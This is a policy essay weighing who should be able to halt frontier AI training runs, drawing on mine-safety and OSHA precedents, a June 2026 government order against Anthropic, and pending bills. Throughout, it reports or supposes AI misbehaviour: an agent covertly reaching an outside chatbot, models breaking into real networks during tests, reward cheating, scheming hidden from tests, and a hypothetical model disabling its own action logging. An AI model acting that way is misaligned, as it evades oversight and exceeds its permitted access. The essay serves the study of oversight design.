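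OpenAI announced its own program on November 16, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organizations and gave each a limited task:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)).
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests, which look for behavior such as deception (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).
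- METR will search for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.
- Goodfire will monitor training by analyzing the inside of the models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

The last two come closest to watching a training run the way a mine inspector watches a tunnel. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of organizations but argued that the terms fell short of Altman's pledge. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of an AI safety research group, pointed out that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that evaluators could ask to speak to more people and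 that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

The restriction on conversations is serious. Fear kept miners at Upper Big Branch from reporting hazards, and an OpenAI engineer might also hesitate to talk to an evaluator who would then have to tell the company.

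An evaluator who sees something alarming can tell the company's managers, who decide whether to continue, and the evaluator's organization can later publish a report. Even an OSHA inspector has more power, because the inspector can recommend a lawsuit. Amodei and Anthropic compare embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in large banks, but those supervisors work for an agency that can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, and METR has no such agency behind it.

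Before Anthropic published its terms, Gyges (2026) objected in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR had no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. That still seems true of METR's legal position. But a company would embarrass itself by expelling its evaluators after a bad finding, so the evaluators may have some influence anyway.

A government evaluator would not necessarily solve this. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a framework that would require CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, to evaluate advanced models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation was not finished by the deadline. The institute concluded that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up. Understaffing also limits a mine agency, but a closed mine has to stay closed even if the inspector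 is late.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. The model had the same underlying abilities as Claude Mythos 5, which only selected organizations could use, but stronger safeguards against misuse. The next day Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for mandatory third-party testing of advanced models. He wrote that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of models that posed unacceptable risks, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted Trump's recent executive order on AI to go further.

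Two days later, on Friday, June 12, the government used an existing law to order his company, Anthropic, to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that day but left its other models running. According to Stan (2026), in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, this appears to have been the first time Washington had forced a commercial AI product offline.

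The company had little formal notice but may have partly anticipated the dispute. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

The letter cited national security but gave no specific details of the concern. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that the government knew of a "jailbreak", a way of getting around the model's safeguards, and that officials had described the evidence only orally. Anthropic later said that the concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities and show how to exploit them.

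Anthropic obeyed the directive but objected to it on three grounds. It said that the jailbreak was narrow and that the vulnerabilities in the demonstration were minor and already known. It also said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. Finally, it argued that if the government recalled every model with a flaw like this, no company could release a new one, because nobody knows how to make perfect safeguards. Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent and fair process set out in law and based on technical facts.

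These are good arguments if Anthropic described the jailbreak accurately. The company had an obvious interest in making the flaw sound small, and the government had given the public no detailed account to compare with Anthropic's. Anthropic had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours with outside groups, including the US government, but this is stronger evidence of care than of safety.

The exact legal basis is also unclear, because Anthropic referred only to "national security authorities" and an export control directive. The Commerce Department's export controls normally rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export. That would explain why the directive covered Anthropic's own staff. The Act also exempts the department's decisions from the law normally used to challenge federal agencies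 in court, so a lawsuit would have been difficult. Using export controls in this way was new. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called it an escalation.

The two sides negotiated an end to the dispute. In late June the government let Anthropic give Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, after 18 days. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to make sure Fable was in "alignment" with US interests. Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its future models before release, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks.

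A mine inspector lifts an order once the danger is gone, but none of the promises Bove describes was a repair to Fable. It is therefore hard to tell whether the government removed a danger, used the order as leverage for cooperation, or did both. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and Bove points out that investors would worry about a government that could switch off the company's products at will.

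A mine operator would also have received a detailed written description of the danger and had a right to a hearing before an independent commission. The senior officials who made the decision about Fable gave the company less explanation than a mine inspector must give a mine operator.

The order is weak evidence about halting a training run. It restricted access to two finished models, and Anthropic could continue training others. A customer who loses access to a model can usually switch to another, and Anthropic could restore the service once the government agreed. Stopping a run partway through would have different consequences, and the danger would be harder to demonstrate because the model would be unfinished.

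### Bills that would put agency leaders in charge

On July 23, 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that would give the Department of Homeland Security explicit power to order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, such as humans losing control of it. Developers of the most powerful models would also have to build in a "kill switch", a reliable way to turn the model off. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the bill would set fines of up to $2 million a day for lacking the switch and up to $20 million a day for disobeying an order.

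At $20 million a day, a full year of defiance would cost a developer $7.3 billion, less than 1% of the $965 billion at which investors valued Anthropic in May. A developer that expected a huge advantage from continuing might pay. The mining law is tougher on this point, because managers who knowingly disobey an order can go to prison.

Under the bill, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of Homeland Security, would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covers. Its rules could determine whether the power to order a stop covers the training of models. One of the models in the Hugging Face attack, which preceded the bill, was unreleased, so a rule that covered only products on sale would have missed part of that attack.

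In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of certain models it judges unsafe. A company could then challenge the decision in federal court, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which draws on Reuters reporting. Under the Mine Act, too, the government can act first and the company can contest the decision afterward. The draft bill would also require developers to aim to prevent catastrophes when designing their products. By mid-September, the senators had not published a text and were still discussing how much power the government should have.

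Congress had passed neither proposal by early December. The House bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on January 3, 2027, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### A draft that would require a court order

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic admitted that a part that would override some state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

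The draft resembles section 13 of the OSH Act in leaving the decision to a judge, but the two differ in several ways.

Section 13 applies even if only one worker is in danger, but Anthropic's draft requires a catastrophe, so a model that was likely to help kill a few people might not be covered.

**How soon the harm must come.** Section 13 treats a danger as imminent if the harm could occur before OSHA's ordinary enforcement, which is slow, could remove the danger. A law that requires "imminent" harm without a similar comparison sets a much stricter test. A training run may produce a dangerous model that harms nobody until someone deploys or steals it months later. A judge could accept that the run was dangerous and still find that the catastrophe was not imminent.

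When OSHA seeks an injunction over an unsafe trench, its lawyers can call an inspector who saw the trench, and judges know that trenches collapse. In an AI case, the government's lawyers would probably depend on evaluators' interpretation of tests that few judges understand. The draft would not require those evaluators to hold a license, so the developer's lawyers would probably attack their qualifications.

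Under the ordinary federal rule, a restraining order issued without notice can last 14 days, compared with five under section 13 of the OSH Act. If Congress left the ordinary rule in place for AI, the government would have longer to prepare its case. A judge is also more likely to act in time to stop a training run, which can last months, than a trenching job that ends by evening. That advantage disappears if the danger comes from a model that is already acting on its own.

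If the Secretary of Labor does nothing, Section 13 lets workers in danger sue to make the Secretary act. Nearly anyone might be at risk from an AI catastrophe, so Congress would find it hard to decide who should have a similar right to sue.

If the government could have acted only under the draft, the draft's test would probably have prevented the June order. Anthropic says the jailbreak exposed minor flaws that other models could also find, which falls far short of an imminent catastrophe. That makes the draft attractive to Anthropic, but it doesn't show that the test is too strict, since the June order may have been a mistake.

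### Amodei's proposal for power over training

A month later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a broader proposal for legislation that would let the government block risky training as well as the release of finished models. Amodei still opposed a general pause, which he considered infeasible and undesirable.

The power would belong to the government. Embedded evaluators are a separate part of the outline, so they would supply evidence for someone else's decision, much as an OSHA inspector does. A law based on the outline would have to name the official who could give the order and specify whether that official must first go to court. Those two choices would determine whether the power worked more like the June directive or section 13.

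Another part of the outline depends less on anyone's judgment of danger. Amodei suggested that a developer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait is meant to prevent AI systems from improving their successors faster than people can check them. An evaluator with access to the company's records could see whether it had waited, just as a nuclear plant's resident inspector can see how long a pump has been broken. It would be harder to decide whether the new model was "much stronger", and the developer would have a strong reason to say it wasn't.

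## Whether one inspector should be able to halt a training run

If an inspector halts a training run by mistake, the developer can usually resume it from the latest checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the partly trained model. Engineers save checkpoints regularly during training, so the company loses the work done since the last one and the time its chips stood idle.

Developers already go back to earlier checkpoints for their own reasons. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) gives the example of a model that cheats on its training tasks so much that it stops improving. Engineers can fix the faulty grading program and resume training from a checkpoint saved before the problem began.

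### What a halt costs

If a training run uses 100,000 chips that cost $2.50 an hour each, leaving them idle costs $250,000 an hour, or $6 million a day. The price is an assumption, because developers rarely publish what they pay. At $5 an hour, the cost would double to $12 million a day. If the last checkpoint was an hour old, the company also has to repeat that hour of training.

The company can reduce the loss by using the chips for other work, but the delay may cost it more than the idle chips do. If the finished model would bring in an extra $10 billion a year, each day's delay in releasing it would put off about $27 million in sales.

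Halting the run is also only one of three measures an evaluator might want. The least disruptive is to isolate an agent by cutting its network connection and canceling its passwords. Engineers can do that in minutes while training continues, and it may be enough if they know where all the agent's copies are.

Halting the run stops the model from learning. In reinforcement learning, it also stops the copies that are practicing tasks. It doesn't affect earlier versions that employees already use for their work, so an evaluator worried about those would need the company to suspend internal use. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list in which Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, criticizes Anthropic for letting Claude "lead" 26% of its AI development tasks. A company that relied on its model to that extent would lose much of its research capacity if it suspended internal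 use.

A law that covered only training runs could miss some dangerous work. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were part of an internal test, so halting a training run might not have stopped them.

### The case for letting the evaluator act alone

Nobody seems to have argued in print that a single embedded evaluator should be able to halt a run. The closest published support is for developers stopping themselves. *Coordinated Pausing*, an early proposal for pauses triggered by test results, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that developers should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The case for giving an evaluator this power therefore rests on analysis of evidence published for other purposes.

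The best argument for letting one inspector halt a training run is speed. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) describes a case at OpenAI in which an agent used the internet's address-lookup system to reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The company shut down the run 2.5 hours after that. An agency head or a judge would probably have only begun to review the case by then.

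But OpenAI stopped that run without an order, so an evaluator with closure power could have saved a couple of hours at most. The power would matter more at a company that hesitated. A company is most likely to hesitate when a run is going well and the warning is ambiguous, which is also when an evaluator is most likely to be wrong.

Future agents may do more harm in the same time. Amodei wrote in September that the Hugging Face attack caused little damage, but worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a disaster would cost $100 billion and a mistaken three-day halt $18 million, immediate power is the better choice under the earlier model as long as the chance of disaster during the wait is above about one in 1,200. That threshold assumes that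 evaluators are right only one time in ten and that review would catch half their mistakes, but nobody knows whether the actual chance is above it.

An evaluator may also see a warning sign partway through training that later disappears. Apollo Research is concerned about scheming, in which a model pursues its own goals and hides them from its developer. Further training can hide the signs of scheming without removing the cause, so someone who tests only the finished model might find nothing.

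This is a strong reason to have evaluators present during training, but a weaker reason to let them halt it. An order to keep every checkpoint and log would preserve the same evidence for far less than $6 million a day. If the unfinished model could already do harm, only halting the run or isolating the model would help.

Senior officials also have more reasons to hesitate. The nuclear regulator let Davis-Besse operate into February largely to spare its owner the cost of an early shutdown. The head of an AI agency would hear from companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and perhaps from White House officials who wanted those companies to stay ahead of China. An evaluator who works in the same building as the engineers faces pressure too, but it is more personal, and may be easier to resist for someone with no political job to lose.

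### What evaluators can recognize

A mine inspector can measure methane with a detector, but an AI evaluator has no instrument with an agreed danger level. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, says that nobody has seen a schemer emerge outside experiments and that it is "not clear how to correctly test for it, even with perfect access". Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. Without a repeatable test, a second evaluator would have trouble checking whether the first was right to halt a run.

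Some failures are easier to check. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on traffic through the platforms the company used to collect human feedback. About 50,000 people had access. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists other errors the company disclosed, including training a model directly on misaligned behavior during a production run and failing to monitor unrestricted agents that had access to sensitive resources.

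A law could make a missing safeguard grounds for halting a training run, much as missing training is grounds for ordering a miner out of a mine. That would partly make up for the lack of an AI equivalent of a methane reading. But like the mining orders that enforce rules, it would miss dangers that no rule covers.

Someone also has to notice the failure, and the break-ins Anthropic disclosed in 2026 are discouraging on this point. In four cybersecurity tests, Claude models got into the real computer systems of outside organizations. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a mistake in a partner's setup had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found three of the cases by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts. It didn't find the fourth, which happened in January, until August,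 while gathering transcripts for METR.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, Claude reviewed those, and the company found no other case as serious. One person reading a flagged transcript every minute for 2,000 hours a year would need 77 years to finish. An evaluator will therefore depend on automated searches, quite possibly ones that use the developer's own model.

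Rein writes that recent incidents left plenty of traces in logs and in the models' written reasoning, because current models are still fairly bad at hiding what they do. But evaluators could have missed these traces, as inspectors at Upper Big Branch overlooked the missing roof supports. Rein also warns that agents may learn to tamper with the systems that record their behavior, which would leave evaluators with less evidence.

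### Evidence that experts read differently

Anthropic has given different explanations of the break-ins. In a letter to Congress, it said they were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. According to Calvin's list, it later backed away from this explanation. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the break-ins to both poor operational security and two problems with the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

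A model that is inside a stranger's network needs to be stopped whether the cause is a bad setting or bad goals, so an evaluator wouldn't have to settle that argument before acting. Mine inspectors can likewise clear an area even when the operator has done nothing wrong. The cause matters more in deciding whether to restart. Engineers can correct a network setting in an hour, but an evaluator who blamed the model's goals might not know what repair to ask for.

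It is harder to decide when nothing has visibly gone wrong. In three reviews in 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low but did not fully accept the company's case:

- In May, METR (2026) reviewed the claim that Anthropic's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It agreed, but mainly because of evidence from outside the company's report. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".
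- In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk from misaligned models was low as of July. They thought this was mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.
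- In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again accepted that catastrophic risk was low. But it thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

The October review is the most relevant to a halt because it concerns models that might act against their developer's wishes, but it has considerable limits. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, without the access that METR's embedded team later received. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, though it did not do so and made no redactions.

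More access did not remove the uncertainty. In the assessment it published in November, METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations" and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure what to make of it.

An evaluator with doubts like these could not honestly find an imminent danger, because weak evidence that a model is safe is different from evidence that it is about to hurt someone. If Congress wanted such doubts to stop a run, it would have to require the developer to show that the run was safe enough before starting it, as a nuclear plant has to meet the conditions of its license. An evaluator who used an inspector's emergency power to stop a run over doubts alone would repeat the mistake of the inspector in the Wyoming Fuel case, who closed a tunnel without believing there was an imminent danger.

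### Who would hold the power

Few people could do this work. Most researchers who can evaluate the most advanced systems work for the companies that build them, according to Tech Policy Press. Outside evaluations also repeatedly involve the same small organizations. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR now has evaluators at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

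A training run continues 168 hours a week. Keeping one evaluator on duty all that time would take at least five people working 40-hour weeks, before accounting for vacations and illness. METR's six-person team at Anthropic could barely cover those hours and would have little time left for research.

Inspectors may also lack independence from the companies they inspect. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. He argues that accounting rules would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic. Friendship could make an evaluator reluctant to halt a run, but it wouldn't explain a mistaken halt, so this objection is mainly about whether the power would ever be used. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei suggested that the testing could be done by a government agency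 or by private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects. Either arrangement would help with independence more than with the shortage of experts.

Evaluators also depend on the developer to explain what they are seeing. Apollo Research concedes that developers know far more about their own runs than an outsider could learn. Developers have an honest reason, as well as a selfish one, to limit what evaluators learn. Some of their most valuable secrets, such as a change to an algorithm, fit in a few sentences, and an evaluator who has learned one can't unlearn it. Anthropic says it can't publish all the information relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive.

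AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that inspectors from the United States and China work inside each other's AI companies. They would have read-only access to messages, code, work logs and records of chip use, and could question employees. The article argues that inspection would reveal little more because governments can already steal most of these secrets. That is a reasonable point about foreign governments, but it will not reassure a company worried about a domestic competitor.

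The proposal says inspectors could see what they need without "the powers of an operator". This does not rule out a power to order a halt, since mine inspectors can order one without operating the machines. AI Frontiers even envisages inspectors forbidding a model's release, or certain kinds of training, if it broke government limits. It comes closer than the other proposals to giving people on site the power of enforcement, but they would be enforcing a rule rather than acting on their own sense of danger.

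### Politics and rivals

Any power to stop AI work could be used for political ends. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, opposed a plan for federal agencies to review models before release. He argued that an administration that controlled a company's access to revenue could demand concessions, first on cybersecurity and later on a model's answers about federal policy. His example is China, where a light registration requirement grew into a veto over AI products.

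Loesel's argument concerns releases, but it also applies to training, most strongly when the power belongs to an agency head, who answers to the president and whose order could last indefinitely. The order that took two Anthropic models offline in June came from senior officials. An evaluator who could stop a run for three days would have much less leverage, since $18 million is a small sum for a company valued at $965 billion. The evaluator's superiors could still abuse the power by choosing a loyal evaluator or encouraging repeated halts. Amodei would limit the power to block releases to four risks (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that speeds up the others) and add protections against favoritism. Similar limits would make sense for training.

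A mistaken halt might also help a competitor. Amodei opposes stopping AI development partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". This is a serious objection to a long halt that applies only to American companies, but it is less serious for a three-day halt, which would lengthen a 90-day run by about 3%. Amodei thinks the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions, and Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. But a company a week ahead of a domestic competitor, and its investors, may consider three days a serious loss.

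### One incident under four designs

A hypothetical incident shows why it matters who can halt a run. At 6 p.m. on a Friday, an embedded evaluator notices that a model in training has switched off the program that records its actions on some machines, leaving a 40-minute gap in the logs. The engineers think the model was only freeing up memory for a task. They may be right, but nobody yet knows what else it did during the gap. The run uses the same 100,000 chips as before, and the developer wants to keep it going while it investigates.

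The table compares four possible laws. The times are guesses.

| Who decides | When the run stops | How long the order lasts | How someone undoes a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator alone | About 6:10 p.m. on Friday | Until the evaluator lifts it or a reviewer cancels it | The evaluator accepts the engineers' explanation, or the developer wins a hearing |
| The evaluator, if a senior official agrees | About 6:40 p.m. on Friday, after a phone call | Up to 72 hours | The official cancels the order, or it expires on Monday evening |
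| The head of an agency | Monday or Tuesday, after staff and lawyers prepare a decision | As long as the law allows | The agency head lifts the order, or the developer sues |
| A judge | Saturday at the earliest, more likely the next week | Up to 14 days without notice to the developer; longer after a hearing | The judge ends the order, or a higher court does |

Suppose the engineers prove at 10 a.m. on Saturday that the gap was harmless. An evaluator who had acted alone could lift the order then, and the company would have lost about $4 million in idle chip time. The cost would be almost the same if an official had agreed to the halt by phone. An agency head or a judge would probably not have stopped the run, so the company would have lost nothing.

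Now suppose the model used the 40 minutes to get into another company's network. An order on Friday evening might stop it from going further, if the evaluator also gets the network connection cut, while waiting until Monday would give it the weekend to continue.

The main danger of the first design is a stubborn evaluator. If the evaluator rejected the engineers' explanation and the review worked as it does in mining, nobody could suspend the order while the review was pending. If the chips sat idle for 57 days, as Utah Power & Light's scoops did, they would cost $342 million. Congress could require a hearing within 24 hours, as California does, or a second evaluator's opinion, as with freight cars. A second opinion is attractive but would require another qualified person and a test both evaluators could apply.

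The 72-hour design, which resembles a clause that Congress dropped from the OSH Act in 1970, limits the cost of the same mistake to $18 million. Its weakness is that the official who must agree by phone may not answer, or may know too little about AI for the agreement to mean anything. The law could let the evaluator hold the run for an hour while trying to reach someone, at a cost of $250,000, and bar a second order based on the same facts. Three days may also be too short to understand what happened. OpenAI gave its outside evaluators six weeks to four months for some assessments. When the 72 hours ran out, the government would have to request a longer halt with incomplete evidence or let the run continue.

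An agency head is better placed to order that longer halt. The agency could check whether other developers' models had done the same thing and weigh the effect on national security. Developers would also know who to blame for a bad decision. These advantages matter little at first, when nobody has yet worked out what the model did.

A judge would protect the developer most but would have the hardest time with the evidence. Under the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October, the government would need to show an imminent catastrophic risk, and a 40-minute gap in the logs almost certainly wouldn't be enough. Calvin criticized the draft for seeming to set an "enormously high bar" for the government to block development or deployment. A lower standard would help, but the lawyers would still need time to explain the logs to the judge.

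A smaller order might make the halt unnecessary. The evaluator could let training continue but order the developer to restore the monitoring, cut the model's network access and keep all its checkpoints. This would barely burden the developer, so there would be little reason to require anyone's approval. If the developer refused, or the model switched the monitoring off again, the evaluator could call the official about halting the run.

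On these assumptions, the 72-hour design works best for this incident. It allows a halt almost as quickly as the evaluator alone and caps the cost of a mistake. This depends on false alarms being uncommon. If evaluators halted a run for 16 hours every week over gaps that turned out to be harmless, the chips would sit idle almost a tenth of the time, and the developer would lose over $200 million a year.
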